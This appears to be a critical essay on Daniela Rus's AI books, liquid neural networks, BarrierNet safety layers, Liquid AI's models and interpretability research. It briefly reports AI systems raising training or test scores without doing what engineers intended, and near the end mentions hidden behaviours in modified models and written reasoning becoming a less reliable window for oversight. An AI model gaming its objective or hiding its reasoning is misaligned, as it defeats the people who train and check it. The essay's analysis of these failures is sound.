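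Wiener added that magic in such tales is literal-minded and delivers what a person asked for, whatever else comes with it. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could be bankrupted by a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match the country's goals, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later made the same point about the Disney film, telling Nautilus that the broom fulfils its task "all too well".

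Rus is right that the broom has a programming glitch, since Mickey forgot to tell it when to stop. But a glitch in a powerful machine that nobody can turn off is a real concern. The story is so close to her own nightmare of systems that people depend on and can't fix that she could have used it as an illustration. The one important difference is that the broom isn't broken, so an inspector looking for faults would find none unless he asked what happens once the cauldron is full.

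Real AI systems have often raised the score engineers use to train or test them without doing what the engineers wanted. This failure looks much more like Wiener's factory than a robot uprising in a film.

Calling robots tools is a good answer to those films. It also keeps responsibility with the people who build and deploy the machines, who shouldn't be able to blame the software. But a machine we call a tool may still do things its users don't want, because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, works out for itself how to reach the goal it is given.

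The comparison also leaves out that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, serves the company that runs it as well as its user. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls the view that AI is just a tool "naive", because AI systems can influence what people believe and decide to serve aims other than those people's own.

At Davos, Shao Tianlan, who runs a robotics company, compared robots to cars and chainsaws, which are useful because clear rules govern who may use them and where. This is a better comparison than the hammer, though a chainsaw doesn't act on its own. The moderator then asked whether AI is "just another tool" or something so powerful that people must be extra careful. Another panellist moved on to remotely operated robots, and Rus talked about the difficulty of getting robots out of the laboratory.

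### Oaths, rules and stewardship

In *The Heart and the Chip*, Rus proposes that developers take a version of the Hippocratic oath and use only renewable power. Publishers Weekly called these recommendations "inadequate to the challenges at hand". That seems right about the oath, at least. Medical ethics has force partly because doctors who violate it can lose their licence, and software developers generally have no such licence. People who intend harm won't take the oath, though it might still help a conscientious engineer refuse an order.

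Rus has proposed stronger remedies elsewhere. She told Quanta that society needs incentives, laws and regulation to keep machines from empowering supervillains, and she told NOVA that the public also needs to be taught what AI can and can't do. *The Mind's Mirror* is more specific. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2024), it calls for federal oversight of AI development and for companies to tell consumers when they have used AI to generate content. The magazine, which had been unimpressed by the remedies in the first book, called these suggestions practical. The Kirkus review mentions a technical defense against hackers called data distillation, in which engineers identify the common features of a data set and build a new set on the same patterns.

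Certification, the basis of her third future, suits some machines much better than others. A port truck moves slowly around a carefully mapped site, so an inspector can write down most of what it has to handle. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent that accepts any request. Her laboratory has a partial answer, which she calls a "barrier net". Engineers add a final layer to a model of any size to force its output into a region that is safe for the task. This keeps the model's decisions within limits, though it doesn't make its reasoning any easier to understand. Someone must also think of the limit beforehand. A barrier net could have kept the water below the rim of Mickey's cauldron, but only if he had thought to set that limit, and he hadn't.

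In the 2025 talk Rus grouped her proposals under the term AI stewardship, a commitment to making AI "truly serve humanity and the planet". It means anticipating problems, reducing harm, and balancing privacy, efficiency, transparency and fairness when they conflict. She said stewardship is "not about slowing innovation" but about guiding it wisely. Yet a few minutes earlier she had said that AI is developing faster than people can build effective governance for it. If she rules out slowing AI down, governance would have to speed up, and she doesn't explain how.

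She was more open to slowing down in 2017. She called for concrete benchmarks to show when people need to worry about AI, and argued that the worst case can't arrive overnight, so anyone who knows the warning signs can "hit the brakes". This is a good idea, and it still allows people to encourage innovation until the signs appear. But she didn't say what the signs were, and without them nobody can tell when to slow down.

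### The trolley problem

Kean is most exasperated by the book's treatment of the trolley problem. In his version, a runaway trolley is about to hit three old people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it towards one young person instead. People disagree strongly about whether to do it, and a self-driving car might face a similar choice. Kean says Rus replies that nobody need bother with such questions, because advanced sensors will let cars spot danger and brake in time to save everyone. He objects that she doesn't consider whether the sensors or brakes might fail. He notes that in her next paragraph she urges readers "to think thoroughly and creatively about all the different things that could go wrong". She also advises her colleagues to consult science-fiction writers about this, and Kean wonders whether she has thought it through herself.

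Rus told NOVA that when her group began its research on autonomous driving in 2015, it first held a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" Engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science-fiction writers met to work out how such a car could cause harm, so that the engineers would know which guardrails to build.

Her practice also supports a better answer than the one Kean attributes to her. She argues that engineers should deploy vehicles only where the sensors and software can handle the conditions, which for now mostly means slow traffic in places like ports. A truck that can always stop within the range of its sensors will rarely have to choose whom to hit. Making such choices rare probably saves more lives than programming the right answer to each one.

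This doesn't settle the ethical question, because a car also makes small trade-offs on ordinary roads. When it gives a cyclist more room, it may move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some risk from the cyclist to its passengers. Engineers can measure those risks with better sensors, but they can't use the measurements to decide how much each person's safety should count. The philosophers and ethicists Rus invited in 2015 are more useful for that decision than better sensors are.

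Rus has also responded to the broader charge that her visions are utopian. She told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that she wants to set ambitious goals while "staying grounded in the practical realities". Her best reply to people who fear a takeover would start from her nightmare. She could propose that nobody may deploy a powerful system until its makers can explain what it does and reliably stop it. Under that rule, it would matter less whether the danger came from a malfunction or from a machine that does its job too well. She already accepts most of the premises for such a rule, but to adopt it she would have to accept that stewardship sometimes does slow innovation.

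## Small, explainable models and Liquid AI

A rule that makers must explain their machines would be easier to follow if the machines were simple. Rus has tried to bring about her third future, in which people understand their tools, largely by making AI models smaller. Her laboratory helped develop neural networks that a person can study neuron by neuron, and in 2023 she and three colleagues launched Liquid AI. The research shows that a very small network can be unusually easy to explain. But the company now builds its models from different parts, and the models are far too big to explain in the same way.

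### A neuron that changes speed

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* inspired the design. Rus told Quanta Magazine that it "has a very happy life on only 302 neurons" and that biologists understand the mathematics of each one. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. Rus and her colleagues gave each neuron a more complicated calculation and wired the neurons differently, with loops that feed signals back.

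A liquid neuron has a state that changes continuously. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) gives this equation for it:

τ(x, t) · dh/dt = −h(t) + f(x(t), h(t), W, b)

Here h(t) is the neuron's state at time t, dh/dt is its rate of change, and x(t) is the input, such as a signal from a camera. The function f gives the value the state is moving towards. W and b are the weights and biases, which are numbers adjusted during training. The time constant τ determines how quickly the state approaches that value.

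Suppose the state starts at 0 and f stays at 1. In 0.2 seconds, the state covers 18% of the distance to its final value if τ is 1 second, and 86% if τ is 0.1 seconds. Older continuous-time networks gave each neuron a fixed τ. In a liquid network, τ depends on the input, so a neuron can respond quickly to a sudden change and slowly when little is happening.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, used a version with more biological detail. When neuron j sends a signal to neuron i, the effective time constant of neuron i is:

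1 / (1/τᵢ + (wᵢⱼ/Cᵢ) · σᵢ(xⱼ))

In this formula, τᵢ is the neuron's time constant when no signal arrives, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, and Cᵢ is the neuron's capacitance, its ability to store charge. The S-shaped function σᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as the state of neuron j, xⱼ, increases. A stronger signal makes the denominator larger, so neuron i responds faster.

A computer usually solves such an equation by taking many tiny time steps, which is slow. Hasani and colleagues later found an approximate closed-form solution, a formula that gives a later state directly from the current state, the input and the elapsed time. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), networks that use the formula are as accurate as the originals and need much less computation. An earlier paper, *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018), had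 proved that the neurons' behaviour stays within a finite range, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that a network will steer a car safely.

Rus told Quanta that ordinary models are frozen after training, while liquid networks "continue to adapt after training, based on the inputs that they see". Only the network's state and time constant change as it runs, while W and b in the equation stay as training left them. The network therefore does not learn from mistakes it makes in use. The contrast between frozen and liquid is smaller than it sounds, because ordinary recurrent networks also carry a state from one moment to the next, and the most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control how fast it forgets.

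Fixed weights may be an advantage for Rus's purposes, because an inspector can certify a network and know that customers will use the same one. A network that kept learning could change after it passed inspection.

### Nineteen neurons and a camera

Lechner and colleagues tested the idea on keeping a car in its lane. They trained several networks on examples of human driving. Their own network used 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections to turn 32 features of the scene into steering commands. They compared it with a convolutional network (the standard kind for images), an LSTM and an older continuous-time network. They first tested the networks on recorded drives, then let each one steer with a clean input and with three levels of added disturbance.

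The LSTM did best on the recordings but failed to drive properly under disturbance, which the liquid network handled better. A good score on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a network can drive.

Rus told Quanta that the conventional solution had tens of thousands of neurons and half a million parameters (the numbers a network learns), compared with 19 neurons and a couple of thousand parameters. The saving is large, but the neuron counts overstate it. Digital Watch's *Researchers develop AI system that mimics biological models* explains that a convolutional network first processes the camera image and picks out what is important before the 19 neurons take over. Yuan (2020), writing for the technology site Synced, reports that the control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's, but that the complete network was 63 times smaller than the conventional one.

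To trace the network's decisions, the researchers looked at which parts of the picture it relied on. Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that these were the kerbside and the horizon, where a good driver would look. The researchers also plotted each neuron's activity and time constant, and compared the activity with the steering angle, to find out what each neuron did in a turn. Hasani said they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Rus adds that they can turn the network into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to the steering command.

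But this explanation starts only after the convolutional network has produced its output. If that network misclassified a shadow as a kerb, the 19 neurons would appear to be following a kerb sensibly. A map of what the network relied on might expose the error, but engineers can draw such maps for big networks too. Having only 19 neurons makes it easier to explain how the car steers given what it has detected, but many dangerous driving mistakes come from misjudging what is there.

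### Safe without an explanation

The barrier net from Rus's laboratory doesn't explain anything, but it can prevent some of those accidents. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, a paper Rus co-wrote, built it from control barrier functions. Engineers first define a function b that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a car that must stay 10 metres from an obstacle, b could be the distance minus 10. The layer then enforces a rule:

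db/dt ≥ −α · b

Here α is a positive number that sets how fast the car may approach. If α is 0.5 per second, the car can close in at up to 10 metres per second from 30 metres away, but only 2 metres per second from 14 metres away. It never crosses the 10-metre line. If the network's command would break the rule, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find a nearby command that satisfies it. Real cars control acceleration rather than speed directly, so the paper uses a higher-order version of the rule.

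Such functions usually make robots too cautious. Xiao and colleagues let the rule vary with the surroundings and trained it along with the rest of the network. They tested the method on merging traffic and on robots navigating in two and three dimensions.

The guarantee holds only if the layer knows where the obstacle is, so the shadow and the kerb are still a problem. The layer also needs a correct model of how commands move the robot. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that the original BarrierNet cannot handle non-affine systems, roughly those in which doubling a command does not double its effect.

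BarrierNet also weakens Rus's case for small models, because engineers can add it to large ones too. For a truck in a port, a barrier that works may well be more useful than an explanation, because it acts before an accident. If so, certification may depend less on understanding the network than her third future suggests.

### From explainable to efficient

Rus co-founded Liquid AI, so she stands to gain financially if customers come to prefer small models. That can't be why she took up the idea, since the research began by 2018, and Lechner and colleagues declared no competing interests in 2020. But the book came out only months after the company launched, which is a good reason to check whether the company's products have the virtues she claims for liquid networks.

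At the launch, Hasani, now the chief executive, said that "accountability and safety of large AI models is of paramount importance". According to MIT News, which summarised a TechCrunch report, he promised models that were "more capital efficient, reliable, explainable and capable". In its current statement of principles, Liquid AI instead calls itself an "efficiency-first" company. It advertises models that save computing power, run anywhere, specialise and protect privacy, though it still says its founders wanted AI to be "highly aligned, and trustworthy". Explainability now appears mainly in advice to staff, who should "prefer techniques that explain themselves over those that only work".

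Rus's emphasis seems to have moved in the same direction. GBH's *When AI Escapes the Data Center*, a podcast interview with her, covers self-driving vehicles, privacy, security and offline access to AI. Its summary presents low energy use as an advantage of liquid networks and doesn't mention explanations.

Efficiency was always part of the case for these models. In 2020 the Austrian institute ISTA promised shorter training and AI for simple systems, as well as interpretability, in its announcement *New deep learning models*. Explainability, however, has gone from a selling point to a regular part of the work.

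The newer arguments are good. A model on a phone can answer a private question without sending it to a data centre, and it works without a connection. But that privacy would also protect Rus's supervillains, because a company can't watch for misuse of a model that runs entirely on someone else's machine.

Liquid AI also says that deployed systems should be "lifelong learners". That would be convenient for users, but it would give up the advantage of fixed weights. Certifiers would have to approve a model that keeps changing after each customer starts using it.

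### What the products are made of

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. To design them, the team ran an automated search that trained many candidate networks, scored them on more than 50 tests and measured their speed and memory use on real devices. The candidates included closed-form liquid networks, but the search repeatedly selected a mixture of gated short convolutions and a few attention layers.

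Attention, the central operation in the models behind chatbots, lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text. A short convolution mixes each token (a word or part of a word) only with its nearest neighbours, here the two before it. The gates multiply the signal by numbers that depend on the input, both before and after the mixing. This is the main resemblance to a liquid neuron, whose response also depends on the input. But these layers don't follow a differential equation and have no time constant, so the models are not liquid networks in the original sense. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* fairly calls them "liquid-inspired".

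The next generation is even closer to an ordinary chatbot model. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 2026) describes a model that uses attention in 11 of its 24 layers.

| | Driving network (2020) | LFM2-1.2B (2025) | LFM3-1.7B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A couple of thousand, according to Rus | 1.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Main parts | 19 liquid neurons, after a convolutional network | 10 convolution and 6 attention layers | 13 convolution and 11 attention layers |
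| Differential equations | Yes | No | No |

The company deserves credit for testing its founders' invention and dropping it when something else worked better. The products also meet Rus's original aim of fitting on a robot's own computer. LFM3's text model takes up about a gigabyte. At the large end of the range, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) presents a model with 24 billion parameters that uses only 2 billion for each token, so it runs quickly on a good laptop.

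The headline claims for all these models are about ability, speed and memory, not explanations of their decisions. Liquid AI does publish some evidence of reliability. One test of factual knowledge lets models decline to answer. Judging by its scores, LFM3-1.7B answered about 7% of questions correctly and 7% wrongly, and declined the rest. Qwen3.5-4B, a rival more than twice its size, got about 16% right and 73% wrong. A robot that declines when it lacks an answer is much safer than one that guesses, so this is progress on the confident falsehoods Rus complains about.

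Small size also causes some failures. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes reasoning models that repeat the same phrase until they run out of space, and reports that small models do this more often. The company's remedy reduces the problem by up to 90%. This is useful, ordinary safety work, but it doesn't make the model easier to explain.

### The energy figures

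According to GBH's summary, liquid networks are up to 1,000 times more energy efficient than traditional approaches, which it doesn't name. That might be true of a tiny control network compared with a huge one, but it isn't evidence about Liquid AI's products, which don't contain liquid neurons. The company reports much smaller gains over models of similar size. LFM2 runs up to twice as fast on ordinary processors, and the 24-billion-parameter model runs up to 1.7 times as fast. These figures measure speed, though faster models often use less energy too.

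The book's comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. They estimated that an automated search through many possible designs for a language model emitted about 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, which is the source of the five-car figure. Training one large model of that type a single time emitted about 192 pounds, so the comparison is misleading if applied to training a typical model in 2019. Training runs have grown so much since then that training a leading model today may well emit more than five cars do over their lifetimes, but the 2019 estimate isn't evidence of that.

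Using less energy per answer also doesn't guarantee using less overall. According to the LFM3 announcement, "dozens of agents can run continuously in the background" because tokens are free on a device. Those agents would still use electricity, and people may run many that they would never have paid to run in a data centre.

### Are large models still black boxes?

Rus's preference for small models depends on her premise that large ones are black boxes, which was close to the standard view when she wrote the book. Researchers thought large networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that studying neurons one at a time was therefore hopeless. In 2023 a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

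The evidence has since changed a good deal. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related ideas on a 35-billion-parameter model. They had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using a neuron's description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

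In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in no more than about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron adds the same name, "John", to the output for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

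So the inside of a large model is now partly readable, but knowing what each neuron does is different from understanding a decision. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The smallest has 270 million parameters, slightly more than Liquid AI's smallest model. Nobody can follow 14,000 neurons the way Lechner and colleagues followed 19, even if every one has a clear label.

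The driving result is hard to carry over to Liquid AI's products mainly because a model with a billion parameters, though small for a chatbot, is far too large for a person to follow on a diagram. If explaining a model requires following its whole calculation, all of these models are too big. If it is enough for software to find and describe the important parts, large models may be explainable too, and small size matters much less than Rus thinks.

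Explanations of the second kind are useful but incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards immediate safety work. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nobody fully understands these networks yet, but the teams' choices about priorities don't prove that full understanding is impossible.

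Some models, including Liquid AI's 24-billion-parameter one, write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey warns that this written reasoning, which seems like an easier way to get an explanation, may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Rus is therefore still right that people can't trace a large model's decisions well enough to certify it as they might certify a brake, but the case for her remedy, a smaller model of the kind her company makes, is weaker. LFM2 contains the same general type of neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied, so the best tools for explaining Liquid AI's products may come from research on the large models she distrusts.
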